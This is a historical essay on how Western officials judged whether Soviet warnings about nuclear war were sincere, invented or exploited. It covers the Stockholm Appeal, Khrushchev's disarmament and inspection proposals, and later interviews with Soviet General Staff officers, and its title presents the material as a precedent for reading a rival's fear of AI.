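# Nuclear Winter and Soviet Disarmament Appeals as Precedents for Reading a Rival State's Fear of AI

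## How a state's stated fear can be read as belief or as strategy

From the late 1940s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Soviet leaders, scientists and peace committees repeatedly warned that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for all of humanity. Western governments had to decide whether Moscow meant it. If it did, the two sides had a common interest to bargain over, but the West also faced a frightened adversary. If not, the warnings were a way to get Western voters to disarm their own side. Washington and Beijing now face much the same problem when each hears the other warn about artificial intelligence. The Cold War is a useful precedent because archives and interviews have since revealed some of the private record, so historians can check some of the guesses.

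In December 1988, an American official recorded in a memorandum what Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, remembered of talks with the president in 1983 and 1984 about Soviet fears of war. As McFarlane recalled, Reagan thought the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways" or "fabricating the appearance of fear" to sway the United States, and that Washington should ignore them in both cases. State Department historians printed the memorandum in an *Editorial Note* to a volume of diplomatic documents. The account is second-hand and was written about five years after the talks. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, contrasts it with a November 1983 diary entry in which Reagan wanted to reassure the Soviets. But Reagan certainly had both explanations in mind. In March 1984, according to another National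 Security Archive collection, he asked the ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether their bluster was propaganda.

### Sincere, invented, exploited

A government's professed fear is the fear of a catastrophe that it states publicly, whatever it privately believes. Such a fear can be read in at least three ways. It may be sincere, meaning that the leaders believe in the danger and speak because of it. It may be invented, meaning that they do not believe in the danger and speak for effect. Or it may be exploited, meaning that they believe in the danger but also choose when to speak, whom to address and what remedy to propose with their own advantage in mind.

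Reagan's question to the ambassador leaves out exploited fear, which is real fear that a government also uses to its advantage. It combines two separate questions, whether Soviet leaders were afraid and whether they were using the fear, though both could be true. If an intelligence service finds a party order to launch a peace campaign, or a secret subsidy to a peace group, that is good evidence of use, and it counts against the idea that Moscow was simply speaking its mind. But it is almost no help in telling invented fear from exploited fear, since a government would issue the same order and pay the same subsidy in both cases. For that, an analyst needs other evidence, such as what the leaders said when they expected no foreigner to hear, or what they gave up because of the fear.

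Most analysts at the time did not frame the problem this way. The CIA historian Ben Fischer, in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, sorts their explanations into propaganda, paranoia and politics. In the propaganda explanation, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was trying to scare West Europeans out of accepting new American missiles, or to scare Soviet workers into working harder. In the paranoia explanation, old and sick leaders had deluded themselves. In the politics explanation, the army and the intelligence services were exaggerating the danger to win budgets, or rivals were using it in a struggle over the succession. Fischer points out that all of these explanations started from the premise that there was no real threat of an American surprise attack. He concludes that American observers were right to call the scare groundless but wrong to call it contrived.

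Different parts of a government may treat the same warning differently. Generals may believe it while the propaganda department merely finds it useful. In a CIA report that the National Security Archive published in 2025, analysts acknowledged that they did not know how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used the war scare for their own ends, or how far it reflected real fear. Whether a fear is sincere is also a separate question from whether it is justified. A state that wrongly but sincerely expects an attack may decide to strike first, so Reagan seems to have been mistaken if, by McFarlane's account, he thought a paranoid fear could safely be ignored.

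### Some terms

Cheap talk is a statement that requires about the same sacrifice from the speaker whether or not it is true. Izvestia's *Peoples of the USSR stand up for peace* (1951) reported that the Soviet peoples had "unanimously signed" a peace appeal. The Soviet government gave up nothing by printing this, and that would have been so even if every signer had been indifferent.

A costly signal is an action that a sincere state would find easier to take than an insincere one. In a 1984 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2013), CIA director William Casey argued that Soviet military behaviour during the war scare carried high costs, which lent Moscow's expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness". The costs matter because an army that only wanted to look frightened could have taken less costly measures.

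A peace offensive is a coordinated series of appeals for peace or disarmament that a rival suspects is meant to weaken its defences. In February 1951 Stalin gave *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, an interview about the Soviet Union's peaceful policy. It appeared four days before a Soviet-sponsored peace organisation met in Berlin, and the Soviet-controlled press praised it for most of a week. According to German History in Documents and Images, the British Foreign Office dismissed the interview as an attempt at exploitation.

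Active measures is the Soviet term for operations, open or covert, meant to influence foreign opinion and policy. The standard example is a forged document planted in an obscure newspaper in the hope that bigger ones will pick it up. But the material can also be true. The U.S. Information Agency's *Soviet Active Measures in the "Post-Cold War" Era* (1992) counts "carefully selected true information" and alarmist slogans among the tools. By that definition, an accurate warning about nuclear war could be an active measure, so the label does not settle whether a warning was true or whether the people who issued it believed it. American officials did not all define the term the same way. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) treats propaganda as distinct from active measures, though closely integrated with them.

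A front organisation presents itself as independent while a government or party directs or funds it. In 1926 Otto Kuusinen, an official of the Communist International, described "a whole solar system" of organisations around the Communist Party, working under its influence but not its mechanical control. The main example in the Cold War cases is the World Peace Council, which had members in dozens of countries and followed Moscow's positions.

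### Who did the persuading

Western readers of a Soviet peace statement needed to know which body had issued it, because these bodies differed in how openly Soviet they were and in how much their members knew about the weapons they warned against.

*The World Peace Council and Soviet Active Measures*, a paper in the CIA's files, describes Boris Ponomarev's International Department, part of the Communist Party's Central Committee, as controlling both the foreign communist parties and the international fronts, with the parties supplying staff for the fronts' national branches. The Central Committee's Secretariat handled even minor matters. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda*, a catalogue of party papers, lists decisions from the summer and autumn of 1979 on money for the Peace Committee of Greece, a delegation to a World Peace Council session in Panama, and logistics for a peace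 conference in the Soviet Union.

Service A, a small KGB unit, did the covert work, which included forgeries, planted stories and other disinformation with no visible Soviet author. *What's Old Is New Again*, a study of Soviet disinformation based on declassified intelligence records, puts Service A's headquarters staff at about 50 officers in 1975 and 80 in 1985. KGB officers abroad proposed subjects, and KGB headquarters, the International Department and the Party's Propaganda Department approved them. In April 1982 Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for 15 years, made active measures the duty of every foreign intelligence officer, which brought in roughly 15,000 people. Ladislav Bittman, a Soviet-bloc disinformation officer who defected, said his strategy was never to invent a big lie out of nothing, because people were unlikely to believe it. Instead, his officers looked for existing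 divisions in a Western society and widened them. Fear of nuclear war suited this approach well because millions of Westerners already felt it.

The Soviet Peace Committee (1949–1991) openly ran the peace campaign inside the Soviet Union and wrote to foreign activists under its own name. In a December 1983 letter, included in the Wilson Center's *Soviet Peace Committee (SPC)*, the committee's president, Yuri Zhukov, invited Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament to join a common struggle. The committee called itself a public organisation, but *Conspiracy of peace* (Vladimir Dobrenko, 2016), a history of the early campaign, traces its dependence on the Central Committee.

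The World Peace Council, the international counterpart, held congresses, awarded prizes and published a journal, but had no formal power. In *Bellicose peace*, Elisabeth Forster (2018) traces it to a Polish initiative of 1948 that the Soviet Union soon took over. The Council wanted members from both blocs, but its Western members were mostly individuals with communist sympathies, some of whom suffered for it at home.

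Statements from the Soviet Academy of Sciences are hard to classify as belief or strategy. The Academy was a real scientific institution, and its members knew the physics. Some of them attended the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The Academy's Presidium and the Party supervised these delegates, and when the conference came to Moscow they argued for positions that the Party had already laid down, such as an end to nuclear tests. A Soviet physicist could be following instructions and still believe what he said, and a Western colleague had no easy way to tell whether he did.

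### The weapons, and why Moscow guarded its secrets

The United States built the first atomic bombs, dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and remains the only state to have used them in war. The Soviet Union let its nuclear research lapse when Germany invaded in 1941, resumed it after learning how far the Americans and British had got, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Forster notes that American weapons were still far ahead in 1950. Both countries had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s and long-range missiles by about 1960, and by the 1970s their nuclear forces were roughly equal. In late 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Fischer's account could reach Soviet command bunkers in under ten minutes.

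The Soviet Union had the advantage on the ground in Europe because it had more soldiers and was closer, and the West relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. A ban that covered only nuclear weapons would therefore have helped Moscow, especially in the early years, whether or not anyone there was afraid.

Secrecy was also more useful to the Soviet side. A foreign government could learn much of what it wanted to know about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. The Soviet Union published very little; Fischer describes Andropov as breaking a long-standing taboo in March 1983 merely by discussing the numbers and capabilities of nuclear weapons in the mass media. Foreign inspectors would have learned far more in the Soviet Union than in the United States. In the years when the Soviet arsenal was the smaller one, they might have learned how small it was and where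 to aim. Both a frightened government and a cheating one would therefore have a reason to refuse inspection.

### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950, about seven months after the first Soviet atomic test, the communist-aligned Permanent Committee of the World Peace Congress, which became the World Peace Council that November, met in Stockholm and launched a petition. It demanded a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control to enforce it, and declared that any government that used them first would be a war criminal. By the organisers' count, more than 273 million people signed within months. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance repeats a later figure of around 500 million in *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*.

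Neither figure measures opinion well. Progressive Geographies' *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic Weapons* (2026) notes that every adult Soviet citizen "signed". In China, Forster found, the Party's Central Committee set a quota of 30 million signatures in May 1950 and raised it to 200 million in August, with a share for each region. The East German peace committee complained that the campaign had become a hunt for record numbers. The Chinese leadership also told its propagandists to say they opposed "aggressive war" rather than simply war, a category that left out the planned conquest of Taiwan and Tibet.

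The House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated communist influence in the United States, read the petition campaign as strategy. Its *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (1951) calls the campaign the "most dangerous hoax ever devised" by international communism. Because the petition came out three months before North Korea invaded the South, the committee took it for a smoke screen. The committee also pointed out that the petition asked for strict control, although Moscow had already rejected the American plan for an international authority with the right to inspect plants inside each country.

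The inspection argument is the better one because it rests on Moscow's refusal to make a major concession, whereas collecting hundreds of millions of signatures took only organising. Still, each side was asking for what suited it. Andrew Bone observes in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* that the Soviet bloc wanted prohibition first, while the Americans, who had the larger arsenal, wanted inspection first.

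The argument from timing is weaker than it looks. Kim Il-sung had been planning to take the South since 1949, but historians disagree about how willing Stalin was. Some historians Forster cites hold that Stalin hung back because he feared a direct clash with a country that had the atomic bomb. If they are right, Moscow feared American nuclear weapons in the same months that it was using other people's fear. The date of the Soviet test does not support the committee's argument either. In early 1950, a government would have wanted the American arsenal banned whether it feared a stronger nuclear rival or merely hoped to remove that rival's advantage.

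Not everyone who worked for the Appeal shared Moscow's reasons. Its leading figure was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate and a member of the French Communist Party, who lost his post at France's Atomic Energy Commission soon afterwards because of his politics. In 1955 he signed the manifesto on nuclear danger that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had drawn up. Russell, who distrusted the Soviet government, refused to endorse a similar petition that the Council launched in Vienna in January of that year, although he shared the fear it expressed. He thought that if nobody could enforce a ban, governments would build the bombs again once a war had started, and that giving up nuclear weapons would give the Russians a military advantage.

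## Khrushchev's disarmament proposals and the dispute over inspection, 1954–1963

### The warning Moscow would not print

While the peace committees were collecting signatures against the atomic bomb, Soviet newspapers published little about what the bomb could do. The official line was that a new world war would destroy capitalism but communism would survive. On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, said that such a war would mean the end of world civilisation. Time's *The Cold War* observed that this was therefore news to Russians.

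Eleven days earlier the United States had set off a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was three times as powerful as scientists had predicted. Its fallout killed a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat. That month Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear programme, and three other senior physicists drafted an article on the danger. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe the draft in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). The physicists wrote that around a hundred hydrogen bombs would make life impossible everywhere on Earth, and they called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. The figure was far too low, but there is no sign that they doubted it. On 1 April the minister in charge of the weapons programme sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, with copies to Malenkov and to the foreign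 minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. He suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists, who were well known abroad and did no weapons work.

Because of that suggestion, the draft is weaker evidence of private belief than it first appears. The minister intended to publish it, and much of it attacks "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's plan for sharing nuclear material for civilian use, as an attempt to disorient world opinion. But the leadership refused to publish it. Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed it. Leaders who had ordered a scare story for foreigners would hardly have suppressed it, and the physicists had little to gain by telling their superiors that the weapons they were building could end life on Earth. The fear therefore looks sincere, at least among the people who knew the weapons best.

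Malenkov had to retreat within weeks. In April he returned to the orthodox position that any atomic attack by the West would lead to the collapse of capitalism. At a closed party meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev called Malenkov's original statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful" and complained that it encouraged hopelessness. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if all must perish, and said it would be better to supply everyone with coffins now. Malenkov lost the premiership the next month.

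Khrushchev soon adopted the view he had condemned. In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, privately told Eisenhower that he favoured abolishing atomic and hydrogen weapons, and asked him to imagine the atmosphere after each side had dropped several hundred. In 1956 a party congress abandoned the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok leave open whether Khrushchev had attacked Malenkov out of loyalty to doctrine or to discredit a rival, but the speed of his conversion suggests rivalry. Either way, party discipline in 1954 and 1955 had pushed Soviet leaders to sound less afraid than some of them were, so a Western reader who believed their confident statements would have been misled.

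By 1958 Khrushchev was using the fear of radiation to support a Soviet diplomatic position, a ban on nuclear tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had estimated that radiation from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might eventually harm about 10,000 people over several thousand years. At Kurchatov's suggestion he wrote a popular version, and Khrushchev personally approved its publication in Soviet magazines for foreign readers. Sakharov believed what he wrote, but the Soviet government distributed it abroad because it also supported the case for a ban.

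### The plan of May 1955 and Open Skies

*The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths 1965), written for the American government's disarmament agency, describes how the Soviet plan of 10 May 1955 adopted several Western positions. Moscow had wanted every major power to cut its forces by a third, but now accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted the Western timing for nuclear disarmament and a single inspection body, and it became the first great power to propose a ban on nuclear tests.

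In the plan, the Soviet government also conceded that inspectors might never find nuclear weapons that a state had hidden. The prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, explained the next day that it was "possible to have controllers, but not to exert control". The government instead proposed that inspectors at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields watch for preparations for an attack, such as an army beginning to move. Western governments replied that fixed control posts could not guard against surprise attack. But Soviet strategists assumed that a nuclear strike would need a large conventional force to follow it up, so the posts may have seemed more useful in Moscow.

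Clemens and Griffiths point out that the Soviet government contradicted itself when it demanded complete nuclear disarmament and admitted, in the same plan, that nobody could be sure of verifying it. The admission was accurate, but it damaged the Soviet case for a simple ban, and a government interested only in propaganda would have had no reason to volunteer it.

The French delegate, Jules Moch, said that the whole thing looked "too good to be true". Western governments then backed away from the positions Moscow had just accepted. At Geneva in July they did not mention their own spring proposals, and Eisenhower instead proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. In September his disarmament representative, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States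 had taken before the summit. Soviet officials could have concluded that Washington's offers were insincere if they judged sincerity by whether a government stood by what it proposed.

Khrushchev dismissed Open Skies as a spying scheme. The plan was certainly lopsided, because the Soviet Union kept much more secret than the United States did. From July 1956, the United States took some of the photographs the plan would have allowed by flying U-2 aircraft over Soviet territory without permission.

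Despite this rejection, the Soviet Union did offer limited inspection. In November 1956 Bulganin proposed aerial inspection within 800 kilometres of the line between the two alliances in Europe. On the eastern side, this zone would have covered the Soviet Union's allies but very little of the Soviet Union itself. When the United States proposed its own zones in 1957, the Soviet counter-offer again covered large areas with Western bases and relatively little Soviet land, although Soviet diplomats said informally that the boundaries were negotiable.

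### General and complete disarmament

On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev told the United Nations General Assembly that all states should disarm completely within four years. Time's *The United Nations* reported that Western delegations had tried to present new proposals before he did but had not anticipated "just how fantastic" his would be. The British foreign secretary had outlined his own three-stage plan the day before, but Khrushchev's went further. Under a declaration that accompanied the speech, states would disband their armed forces in the second stage and destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles in the third, after which they would keep only police with light firearms. International inspectors would get "free access to all objects of control" once disarmament was complete.

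In case the West was not ready for this, Khrushchev also listed smaller measures, including a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, a pact against surprise attack and the removal of foreign troops from European countries. Clemens and Griffiths trace this combination to Soviet diplomacy at the League of Nations, where Maxim Litvinov proposed sweeping disarmament plans in the late 1920s and early 1930s and followed them with limited ones. They conclude that Moscow took its 1955 and early 1956 plans relatively seriously but proposed the comprehensive plans of 1957 to 1962 mainly for propaganda, while the more serious talks dealt with partial measures.

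In June 1960 Moscow revised its disarmament plan so that the first stage would destroy every missile and bomber able to deliver a nuclear weapon and close every foreign base. The United States and Britain would have lost their main means of deterrence at once, and American forces would have had to leave Europe. Later that month the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, that new proposals would arrive within days, but the communist delegations walked out before they came.

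Clemens and Griffiths wrote in 1965 under an American government contract. They had no access to Soviet archives and inferred motives from negotiating behaviour. A document that has since come out of the party archive supports part of their reading and complicates the rest.

### The troop cut

In *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium* (1959), sent to the party's ruling committee on 8 December, Khrushchev was pleased that even governments opposed to disarmament could not say so openly, because the public had liked his United Nations speech. He worried that the proposal would disappear into the "labyrinths" of the ten-nation committee due to discuss it. To keep the initiative, he wanted to cut the Soviet armed forces by a million or a million and a half men, whatever other states did.

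Khrushchev told his colleagues that cutting the army would be safe because nobody in Europe would dare to attack a country that could erase its enemies "from the face of the Earth" with nuclear missiles. He argued that it made no sense to maintain a huge army as well, and that the money would do more good in the economy. If Western governments kept their own large armies, he said, they would drain their budgets and help communism win the economic competition.

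The note, written for about two dozen Soviet officials, is full of calculation about prestige and pressure on opponents, but it also contains the statement "we do not seek war". Khrushchev understood why foreigners doubted him. He wrote that the largest army in the world frightened even "honest people" abroad, who would welcome disarmament but feared that the Soviet proposals were a "tactical move", since Moscow kept offering reductions and made none at home. He proposed an actual reduction as a costly signal because he knew that speeches alone would not convince them.

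Dread of nuclear war is harder to find in the note. Khrushchev treats the weapons as a source of security and never gives the danger to humanity as a reason to disarm. He may still have feared nuclear war, since he was trying to persuade colleagues that a cut was safe, and expressing alarm would not have helped his case. But the note is better evidence that he did not intend to attack than that he was afraid.

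The Presidium approved the idea within a week and summoned the military district commanders to a conference on carrying it out, according to its decision in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million men. He later told the American ambassador during a sleigh ride that he had needed all his authority to persuade the military, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. He had an interest in telling an American this, but the size of the cut makes some military resistance likely.

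Washington had mixed reactions to the announcement. According to the U.S. Department of State's *FRUS, 1958-60*, a collection of diplomatic records, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the speech was "very tough", especially from the military point of view. Khrushchev had claimed a substantial lead in missiles, but he had also acknowledged, as the CIA (1960) noted that month, that the West could inflict "great calamities" on the Soviet Union in a general war. The U.S. Department of State had already concluded that Moscow hoped its January 1958 troop cut would calm Western anxieties about Soviet technology and so slow the West's military preparations.

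How much the Soviet Union sacrificed to send this signal is debatable. Time's *Russia* pointed to a severe labour shortage that the demobilised soldiers would relieve, so a government with no particular fear of war might have made the same troop cut, though one preparing to invade Western Europe probably would not have. The cut was also reversible, and Khrushchev suspended it in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, blaming Western military preparations.

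### What the inspectors would count

Both sides said they wanted inspection, but they meant different things by it. In messages of June 1960, preserved in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Khrushchev complained that the West was proposing "control without disarmament", which he called espionage. Western negotiators complained that his offer to disarm included no controls.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and promises to destroy 300. Under the Soviet plans, inspectors would watch the destruction of the 300. Washington also wanted them to check that only 700 remained. Without that check, a state that had started with 1,200 could keep 900 without the inspectors noticing. Moscow refused to let anyone verify either the starting figure or the remainder, objecting that inspecting weapons a state was still allowed to keep would give an enemy a list of targets before the country was any safer.

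The two sides came closest to agreement in September 1961, after private talks between Zorin and the American John McCloy. Their joint statement set out eight principles for future negotiations. The United States committed to general and complete disarmament and to a time limit for each stage. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that one stage follow another automatically, and agreed that each stage should begin only after a review confirmed that states had carried out and verified the previous one. McCloy also wanted a sentence providing for verification that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage", but Zorin refused and it was left out.

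The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 kept to this position, giving inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time only after complete disarmament. The Americans proposed a compromise, inspection by zones, in which a state would open part of its territory at first and more as disarmament went on. Moscow rejected this as espionage too. But in September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted that the two powers might keep a small number of missiles until the end of the second stage, as insurance against cheating. Clemens and Griffiths report that when Western diplomats asked for details, the Soviet delegation insisted that they first accept the idea in principle.

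### The test-ban quotas

The dispute over inspection continued in the negotiations for a nuclear test ban, where the two governments eventually bargained over single-digit numbers of inspections. In 1958 Soviet and Western scientists agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations, with ships and aircraft, could detect most explosions. Underground tests were the difficulty, because each year between 20 and 100 tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more might be either earthquakes or bombs, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out. In early 1959 the Americans presented data from new tests in Nevada which suggested that the problem was about twice as large. The Soviet side at first suspected a manoeuvre and refused to reopen the question.

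In April 1959 Khrushchev took up British prime minister Harold Macmillan's suggestion of a fixed number of inspections a year. In July 1960 the Soviet delegation proposed three. In 1961 the United States was asking for 12 to 20, and the Soviet Union then withdrew its consent to any. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three in a letter to President Kennedy. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated that this number would be acceptable, which Dean denied. The United States asked for eight to ten and lowered its request to seven in early 1963. The Soviet Union stayed at three and then withdrew the offer.

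The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would find at least one test about 28 per cent of the time, and seven visits about 55 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious sites, but a government thinking of cheating would still have cared about the number of visits.

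Khrushchev gave a political explanation for the Soviet refusal when Norman Cousins, an American editor, visited him in April 1963. He said he had persuaded his own government to accept three inspections in the belief that this would produce a treaty, and that the American demand for more had made him look foolish. Cousins was sympathetic and would repeat the complaint to Kennedy, so it was also a bargaining move. But if it was even partly true, three inspections had been a real concession in Moscow, and American officials had mistaken it for stalling.

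The treaty that the two governments and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. It did not ban underground tests and required no inspectors. Eisenhower had proposed a similar first step in April 1959, but Khrushchev had rejected it.

### Whether refusing inspection proved bad faith

Even a frightened Soviet government had a reason to refuse inspection, and the state of its missile force made that reason strong around 1960. Many Western officials, however, took the refusals as proof that Moscow was not sincere about disarmament.

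Khrushchev had been boasting of a missile lead since 1957, but the boast was mostly empty. The Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles that could hit Europe, but in 1961 it had only a handful of launchers, usually put at four, for missiles that could reach the United States. That April Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the West, quoted a Soviet general as saying of the long-range force, "we don't have a damn thing". William Burr, writing in the same Wilson Center bulletin as Smirnov and Zubok, summarises a Pentagon history of the arms race which suggests Khrushchev and his generals may have thought a "strategic bluff" necessary to hide their weakness. Inspectors with a right to count the remaining missiles would have exposed the bluff within weeks.

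Khrushchev gave this reason himself in the memoirs he dictated after his fall. He said inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak, which might have encouraged an attack. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, remembered asking his father how he could claim to be turning out missiles like sausages when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it. Both men were recalling events years later, but their accounts fit Penkovsky's report, and an old leader looking for credit would be unlikely to invent a story about his own weakness.

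What Moscow was willing to open to inspection points the same way. At a conference on surprise attack in November 1958, Soviet delegates offered 28 control posts at railway junctions, ports and main roads on their alliance's territory, including six in the Soviet Union. They rejected Western proposals for inspecting missiles and bombers. A government with a large army and few long-range missiles would have drawn the line there, and so would one planning to cheat on missiles. However, most of the launchers that a cheating government would have needed to hide did not exist yet.

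The secrecy that protected a state afraid of attack also let Khrushchev threaten other countries with missiles he did not have. Smirnov and Zubok use a party meeting from June 1957 to show that he and his supporters believed their rocket threats against Britain and France had decided the Suez crisis of 1956. He later relied on the same bluff when he made demands over Berlin. The bluff made his professed fear harder to believe, because Western governments heard warnings about the horrors of war from a man who claimed to be winning the arms race.

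Missile weakness also fails to explain some of the timing. Moscow had not yet tested an intercontinental missile, or begun to boast about one, when it retreated from the inspection terms it had accepted in 1955 and early 1956. By September 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence had led the United States to lower its estimate of Soviet long-range launchers to between 10 and 25, so there was much less left to hide when Khrushchev refused to raise the number of test-ban inspections from three to seven. Visits to the sites of a few tremors would have revealed little about missiles in any case.

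The Soviet refusals of inspection are therefore better evidence of how serious Khrushchev's proposals were than of whether his fear was real. He can hardly have expected Western governments to abolish their armies on terms that kept inspectors from counting the remaining weapons, and his note to the Presidium shows how much he valued the publicity. He may still have dreaded nuclear war. Weakness was not the only reason for the refusals, because Moscow kept rejecting intrusive inspection after its nuclear force had caught up, until Gorbachev accepted it in 1986 and 1987.

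## What Soviet commanders later said they believed about nuclear war

In a 1959 note to his colleagues, Khrushchev treated nuclear missiles as a source of safety. The best evidence of what the next generation of Soviet leaders and generals privately expected comes from interviews with retired officers, weapons designers and party officials, conducted between 1989 and 1994 by John Hines, an American analyst and former army officer. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, reproduced the records of interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans. They wrote the study at BDM, a defence contractor, for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military strength. The National Security Archive released it with a commentary by Burr and Savranskaya (2009), *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials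 Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

### How far to trust the interviews

Hines worked from a list of questions and went back to the best-informed people several times. Many interviewees disliked tape recorders, especially in 1989 and 1990, when some were not yet convinced that the Cold War was over. The records therefore range from tape transcripts to notes and summaries that Hines wrote from memory. He tried to interview each person alone so that colleagues would not intimidate or echo one another, but those who had arranged a meeting sometimes joined in.

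Most of the relevant testimony comes from two men. General Andrian Danilevich served from 1964 to 1990 on the General Staff, which planned Soviet wars, and directed the writing of its top-secret manual on strategy. Vitalii Tsygichko, a former artillery colonel, built mathematical models of war at a General Staff institute. Danilevich's fullest interviews were taped, but Tsygichko's exist only as Hines's notes. The two are not fully independent witnesses, because Tsygichko had worked under Danilevich's guidance and praised him to Hines.

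Hines had a stake in the results. His doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), was based on the same interviews. In it he complained that American intelligence had often presented ideology to policymakers as fact, and he called Danilevich a very important collaborator. But he also showed drafts to Richard Pipes, the best-known defender of the view that the interviews seemed to refute.

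Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, wrote in a September 1995 memorandum that he was not entirely satisfied with the report's findings and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya read the memorandum to mean that Marshall doubted the claim that arms manufacturers, more than the military, had decided how many weapons the country built. The witnesses also disagreed about this. Tsygichko thought Americans had overestimated the General Staff's influence, while Danilevich said it had the decisive voice in military-technical policy. Marshall's doubt concerns why the arsenal grew, not what officers thought would happen if anyone used it.

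The former Soviet officers also had a motive to appear sensible, since their side had lost and an American was asking whether they had been reckless. But Danilevich said several things that reflected badly on him and his colleagues. He thought the Soviet Union would have used its nuclear weapons if a crisis had passed some threshold, and he admitted that the General Staff had altered its models to make nuclear war look less destructive.

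### The studies of 1968, 1972 and 1981

The 1968 study is the least well supported. According to Burr and Savranskaya, it came from the Defence Ministry and showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. They cite Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the missile industry's main research institute and so belonged to a different ministry. Tsygichko told Hines about a 1968 General Staff study of nuclear effects, but it may not have been the same one.

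The 1972 exercise is much better documented. In September 1992, Danilevich told Hines and colleagues on tape that it was the last of three exercises in the early 1970s. It began with an American first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, attended with the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and the defence minister, Andrei Grechko. The General Staff had modelled an attack with 70 per cent of the American strategic arsenal. It told them that the attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, about a third of the population, destroy 85 per cent of industry, and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a fatal dose.

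Danilevich said Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified". The exercise included launching real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had a button to press. Danilevich, standing on the other side of Grechko, remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really just an exercise.

Danilevich described the exercise again in December 1992, and Hines's summary of that conversation lists different effects: the loss of all the ground and naval forces and 80 per cent of the strategic bombers, and radiation of 400 to 3,000 roentgens. It lists Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state, as present and does not mention Kosygin. The two versions are compatible, but the summary gives no figure for deaths or industry, so the 80 million and the 85 per cent rest on one man's memory of a briefing twenty years earlier. Brezhnev's trembling has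 slightly more support, because Danilevich had already described it in December 1990, though as something that happened at exercises in general.

Danilevich wrote the summary of the 1972 study himself. He said it was never published, even inside the military, because his superiors judged it too damaging to morale and resolve, and that all the results were "buried". Analysts then made later models more optimistic by assuming that some warheads would fail or miss and that fewer would explode at ground level, where a blast throws up the most fallout. These models made commanders somewhat more willing to contemplate nuclear war, and by Danilevich's account this lasted until the early or mid-1980s.

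Tsygichko told a similar story about a different study. According to the National Security Archive's *Summary of Interview*, he briefed Viktor Kulikov, the chief of the General Staff, in 1973 on a model of nuclear war in Europe. The model showed that if Soviet forces carried out even their basic plan of striking every NATO airfield with nuclear weapons, the prevailing winds would carry contamination east over their own troops and the western Soviet Union. Kulikov told him to change the conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his job, but Kulikov's staff classified the findings so highly that hardly anyone could read them. Exercise maps continued to show contamination in separate patches that troops could drive around.

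Like the physicists' draft of 1954, these studies contained conclusions that superiors did not want to hear, but this time nobody was writing with foreign readers in mind. They are stronger evidence of sincere fear than any public warning, but they show only that the analysts believed their findings. Tsygichko was sure that Kulikov privately accepted the findings too, but he was judging from a hostile meeting. General Makhmut Gareev disputed them because he calculated that losses would be small enough for an offensive to continue.

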